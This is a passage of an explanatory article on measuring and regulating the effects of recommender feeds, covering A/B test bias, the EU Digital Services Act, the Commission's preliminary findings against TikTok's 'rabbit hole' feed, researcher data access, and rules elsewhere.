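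Counterfactual bots have no opinions to change, so researchers who want to measure persuasion need to randomly assign human participants to altered feeds. Piccardi's team did this on X without the company's help, and did not need to know why X's model ranked posts as it did.

Outsiders can alter only the feeds of people who volunteer, usually on desktop computers and for a few weeks or months. Platforms don't have these restrictions. In their experiments, neither outsiders nor platforms can easily change what creators post in response to a new ranking.

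### What the company's own tests miss

Companies usually judge a new ranking by an A/B test, which shows two versions to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. In Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, two engineers at the games platform Roblox explain how such a test can be wrong about a full launch even when the company has run it correctly. They define the error as

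$$\text{bias} = \tau_{\text{exp}} - \tau^{*}$$

where $\tau_{\text{exp}}$ is the difference between the two groups during the test. $\tau^{*}$ is the difference between a platform where everyone has the new version and one where everyone has the old one, after users, creators and models have adapted.

Suppose a video platform tests a ranking that favours home-repair tutorials on 5% of its users. There are few good tutorials, so these users watch 30 minutes a day, the same as other users, and the measured effect is zero. If the platform launched the ranking for everyone, creators would notice the demand and make better tutorials, and average viewing would rise to 33 minutes. The test therefore underestimates the effect by 3 minutes a day (a bias of −3), and the company would probably drop the idea because it saw no benefit.

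Tests that compare a new version of a recommender with the old one can be misleading for reasons that don't involve creators. A post may need a large audience before it becomes popular, and a multiplayer game recommended to only a few test users may not have enough players. Both versions also usually learn from data produced mainly by the old one, which gives the old one an advantage. Zheng and Zhao therefore expect tests to underestimate new versions in most cases.

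A test can also overestimate the effect of a change. Suppose a ranking that rewards misleading headlines raises viewing by one minute during a test, while most headlines on the platform are still honest. After a full launch, creators write more misleading headlines, users stop trusting the site, and viewing falls by two minutes. The bias is then 1 − (−2) = +3 minutes, and the company has launched a ranking that harms both its users and itself.

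Roblox introduced a new thumbnail format in two phases, for different groups of users. Tests before each phase showed no significant effect, but analyses after each launch showed an improvement. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators had redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format, and that the algorithm had given more exposure to content that benefited from it. Changes to the ranking objective also looked better after launch than in the tests. The paper gives no effect sizes and doesn't explain how the later analyses ruled out other causes, so it is better evidence that the problem occurs than of how large it is.

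Training each version only on its own group's data would make the comparison fairer, but Zheng and Zhao warn that this can take too many resources at scale. A less demanding check is to increase the new version's share of users in stages, including a period at 50%, and see whether its measured effect grows. Both groups still choose from the same pool of posts, so the comparison misses any change in what creators make for everyone.

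These problems affect tests of clicks and watch time, which companies can measure within days. Effects on taste are harder to detect. If a company gives everyone the winning version after two weeks, it loses its control group before tastes have had much time to change. It could avoid this by keeping a random group of users on the old ranking for a year.

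## Can a platform be held responsible for effects that its model does not reveal?

Regulators who suspect that a recommender system harms people can demand that the company explain how the system works, or that it measure the system's effects on people and limit the harm.

An explanation of a recommender system is useful only if it describes the system in use, people outside the company can understand it, and it bears on the harm in question. It can completely settle some disputes, such as whether a company rewards watch time or has kept a promise to stop doing so, because an inspector can check the code and weights. But it is little help when the harm is a slow change in users, which inspectors couldn't see even in a fully readable model.

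A platform can be held responsible for its recommender's effects even if nobody can interpret the model. This requires a measurable outcome, another feed for comparison, and a decision about how much harm is too much. The platform can evade responsibility by choosing an outcome that was unlikely to change, ending the test early, or reporting only an average.

Suppose a feed lowers well-being by 5 points out of 100 for the 1% of users who are already depressed and affects nobody else. Average well-being then falls by 0.05 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, a test with a million people in each group has a margin of error of about 0.055 points, so the company could honestly report no significant effect. Among the 10,000 depressed users in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.55 points, so the test would clearly detect the 5-point fall.

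Companies may also prefer not to look for these effects. If the law holds them responsible only for harms they know about, each study of their users adds to their legal risk. The DSA therefore makes inadequate investigation itself a breach.

### What the DSA requires, step by step

The European Commission can designate a platform as "very large" if about 10% of the EU's population, roughly 45 million people, uses it each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A video app with 50 million monthly users in the EU would meet that threshold. The Commission itself then enforces the extra duties that come with this status. In August 2026 it added Reddit and Roblox to the list, along with ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine.

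Under Article 27, the app must state the main parameters of its recommender system in its terms and conditions, in plain language. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, this includes the most significant criteria and any options users have to change them. A sentence such as "we rank videos mainly by how long we expect you to watch" would show users what the company rewards, but not how a year of such ranking affects them.

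Article 38 requires the app to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to work out things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed qualifies, as does a list of popular videos that is the same for everyone, although such a list can still favour whatever gets the most engagement.

Articles 34 and 35 set out the duties about effects. The company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact. These risks include illegal content, damage to fundamental rights or elections, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being (Eva Lievens, Vita Shala and Valerie Verdoodt, *Just One More Video…*, Verfassungsblog, 2026). The company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, which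 may include changing the recommender.

Article 37 requires the company to pay for an independent audit each year. The auditors can judge whether the company investigated its risks properly. But if the company never counted how often users see ten sad videos in a row, the auditors have no figure to check unless they collect the data themselves.

Article 40 gives regulators access to data and lets them demand explanations of how a recommender works and how the company tests it. It also lets approved researchers request nonpublic data, so that people other than the company and its paid auditors can study the effects.

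### The charge against TikTok

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. On 10 July, it made similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) called on Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta disagreed with the findings.

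On 6 November the European Commission turned to the ranking itself, accusing TikTok in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* of failing to deal with a "rabbit hole effect". It meant long runs of similar videos, not the increasingly extreme videos that Tufekci had described on YouTube. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social network's engagement-based recommender.

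The more someone watches or likes videos on a subject, the more of them TikTok's feed recommends, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission argues that this endless repetition can damage people's mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. Investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because they were concerned about the sequence, not any single video.

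The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed this risk, although its own reports identified parts of it, and that its safeguards did not work well enough. TikTok's attempts to vary the feed did not reduce repetition enough. Officials said that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. In the press release, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission blames the ranking for putting viewing time ahead of users' requests to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly.

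None of this requires a user's preferences to change. A girl who watches forty videos about dieting may like them no more than she did at the start, and may wish they would stop. The Commission claims that TikTok wrongly treats her viewing as a sign of interest and that the resulting feed is bad for her.

TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The finding is not final. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before any decision, which could carry a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, does not publish its revenue, but *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that it hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025,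 which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

A decision may take a long time. In its case against X, the Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a final decision. At that pace, the rabbit-hole case would end in April 2028, not counting any appeal.

### What evidence would prove or rebut it?

The allegation that TikTok failed to assess the risk is mostly about documents. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined TikTok's 2025 risk report and found that it gives one set of ratings to a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which covers excessive use, social comparison and dangerous challenges as well as repetitive content. TikTok rated the category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

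Part of the evidence for that improvement is the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the safeguard against repetition deals with videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether it works. The report also doesn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates, and its measure of user controls is how many people adopt them, not how their feeds change afterwards. If Isola's reading is right, the Commission has a good case on assessment whatever the feed's effects turn out to be.

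Outsiders can count videos to test whether the feed becomes repetitive. The Commission analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and other experts, and also obtained internal documents and data. An official said the team "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes research by Amnesty International, which found that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, within an hour. Such tests show that a feed can do this, but not how many real users experience it.

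Harm is harder to establish. People who are already depressed may watch more sad videos, so a correlation between the two would not show that the videos cause depression. An experiment could test whether they do. Suppose TikTok took users who had recently watched ten sad videos and randomly assigned each of them to one of three feeds for a month. The results below are invented.

| Feed | Sad videos | Users reporting low mood |
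|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 30% | 24% |
| TikTok's present safeguard | 24% | 24% |
| Viewing time ignored | 8% | 20% |

These results would support the Commission. The present safeguard would remove only a fifth of the sad videos and would not improve mood, while the Commission's remedy would do much better on both measures. If low mood stayed at 24% in all three groups, TikTok would have good evidence against the claim of harm, at least over one month. It would still have to explain why it hadn't run the test before filing its risk report.

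TikTok may already hold some data of this kind. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported that an internal review found the company had left a control group of about 10% of its users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16, after TikTok had shown him a run of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the whole control group with other users might show what the changes did on average, though his death doesn't show what they would have done for him. The case also shows why regulators should be wary of ordering new tests that leave some people without protection. They could instead ask for the results of past experiments, or require a company to compare one safeguard with another.

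### How researchers' access has worked

Since 28 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for platforms' non-public data. A national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator vets each request before the platform receives it. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, notes that the data can include personalised recommendation histories and internal documents.

Catalina Goanta and Adriana Iamnitchi's team applied on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) explain in *If at first you don’t succeed* that it failed on five of seven counts, including data security and independence from commercial interests. The team even failed to prove that its members were eligible researchers, because it had sent university documents in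 a language the regulator does not use. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise colleagues to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is a small number for the whole EU, though the system was only seven months old.

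Under a separate provision, researchers apply directly to platforms for data that is already public. X has rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters, according to figures on the blog snurb.info. The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA against X, partly for obstructing such research. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that platforms may not use prices to restrict access, and that their contracts may not ban scraping (automated copying of public pages).

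Even researchers whose applications succeed may not get the data they need to measure effects. A user's recommendation history can show that sad videos became more common, but not whether the feed made the user sadder. The most useful records would be those from a platform's own experiments, showing which version of the feed each user had and what happened afterwards. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that because the DSA never defines "data", companies can narrow it to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. That would exclude most of these experimental records. Article 40 covers only data, so researchers also can't use it to make a platform run a new experiment.

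### Outside the EU

In the United States, people who sue platforms must usually prove that a product harmed them in particular. This standard is harder to meet than the DSA's, because even a perfect experiment shows only that a feed raises the risk of harm across a group. Platforms can also defend themselves with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating online services as the publishers of their users' posts, and with the First Amendment, which protects the companies' own speech.

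Plaintiffs try to get around Section 230 by suing over design, such as ranking and infinite scroll, and courts have disagreed about whether this works. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one federal appeals court held that recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another appeals court rejected a claim that Facebook's ranking had helped radicalise the gunman in the 2015 Charleston church shooting.

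The two defences are in tension, because a company that calls its feed its own speech weakens its claim that it merely carries other people's posts. If it instead says that the feed just responds to users' behaviour, the First Amendment may protect the feed less. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as expression, but left open the status of feeds that respond only to what users do.

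Some cases have ended without a ruling on these questions. TikTok settled one lawsuit over addictive design shortly before the Commission's February finding, and has since settled with Alabama. EU officials told Martin that the Alabama agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case does.

Several states have instead restricted feeds for minors. A 2024 California law bars platforms from showing minors feeds personalised with their data unless a parent agrees, and a federal appeals court declined to block most of the law in 2025. A similar New York law, also passed in 2024, takes effect only after the state's attorney general issues final rules. These laws regulate a method of ranking, so a state doesn't have to prove that a particular feed harmed anyone. In November 2026 a headline in ChinaTechNews.com's *TikTok faces EU charges over 'rabbit hole' algorithm* (2026)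 reported that Google, Meta and TikTok were suing to block a California law on young people's use of social media.

Australia has barred children under 16 from social media since December 2025. It is also moving towards making chronological feeds the default, which would affect people who never open their settings.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to explain their systems and also limit the effects those systems may have. Companies must publish the basic principles of their systems, let users switch off personalised recommendations and let them delete the labels used to target them. Services able to influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government. The rules also forbid designs that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. But they require platforms to promote "mainstream" values, so the regulator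 that protects users from manipulation also tells companies which views to favour. Independent researchers would have little chance of auditing the state's influence on the feed.

### Objections to regulating effects

One objection, on free expression grounds, is that people choose to watch a feed of lawful videos. Cláudia Ascensão Nunes, a Portuguese commentator, argues that personal responsibility, competition and innovation should govern the feed's design, not the state. The Commission replies that it isn't asking TikTok to remove anything, but this only partly answers the objection. A platform can't limit runs of sad videos without deciding which videos are sad, and it might bury a support group for bereaved parents. Ignoring viewing time avoids this problem because the same rule applies to every subject. It would also make the feed worse at finding things people enjoy but never think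 to ask for.

The law may also be too vague to support such specific orders. Julian Morgan, in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), makes this argument about the July finding against Meta. He notes that Articles 34 and 35 never mention autoplay or infinite scroll, and argues that a company should be able to tell from a law what it must do before it faces a fine. The objection is weaker against the rabbit-hole finding, because Article 35 lists changes to recommender systems among the possible measures. It still counts against the demand that TikTok drop one signal. Morgan wants the Commission to publish detailed guidelines first, which the DSA allows. Dittmer, who works for Amnesty and welcomes the case, also wants binding standards that companies must prove they meet.

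The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired that provision.

Companies worry that disclosure will expose trade secrets or help spammers. Article 40 allows a platform to object to a researcher's request on security or confidentiality grounds, but it must then propose another way to provide the data. Measuring effects also reveals less than publishing a model does. The Commission keeps its own test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. TikTok therefore needs to examine those methods in the case file to contest the results properly.

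Privacy is a more serious difficulty. A history of recommended videos can reveal someone's illness, religion or sexuality. To find harm among depressed users, as in the earlier example, someone has to know who is depressed. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, limits requests to data that is necessary and proportionate for the research. Researchers could reduce the risk by surveying volunteers about their mood and having the platform calculate results by group, without handing over individual histories. They would then depend on the company's calculations, so an auditor would have to check a sample.

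Finally, companies may comply only on paper. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the newest risk assessments and audits as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, and their publication has built an AI tool to search them. Regulators could ask for something shorter. Before each year's assessment, a company would state which outcome it will measure, in which groups, compared with which feed and for how long. It would then have to publish the result, even if embarrassing. A company could still choose a weak test, but critics could object before the results were known.

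### When an off switch comes too late

In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm on changed some political views, but switching it off did not change them back. This suggests that people cannot always undo a feed's influence by leaving it, although off-switch rules such as Article 38 assume they can. An off switch may therefore do more for a new user than for someone who has used the feed for five years. This favours a chronological default for new accounts, although the evidence comes from one platform in one summer and concerns politics, not mental health.

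A chronological feed has its own drawbacks. On Facebook in 2020, it contained more material from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic feed did. It could also preserve the effects of earlier recommendations. If a TikTok user has followed thirty dieting accounts that the algorithm recommended, a feed of followed accounts will still be full of dieting videos.

A better off switch might also list the accounts a user followed because of recommendations and let her choose which to keep. Regulators could have a platform test this by giving some long-standing users the ordinary switch and others the switch with the list, then comparing the two groups' feeds and well-being three months later.
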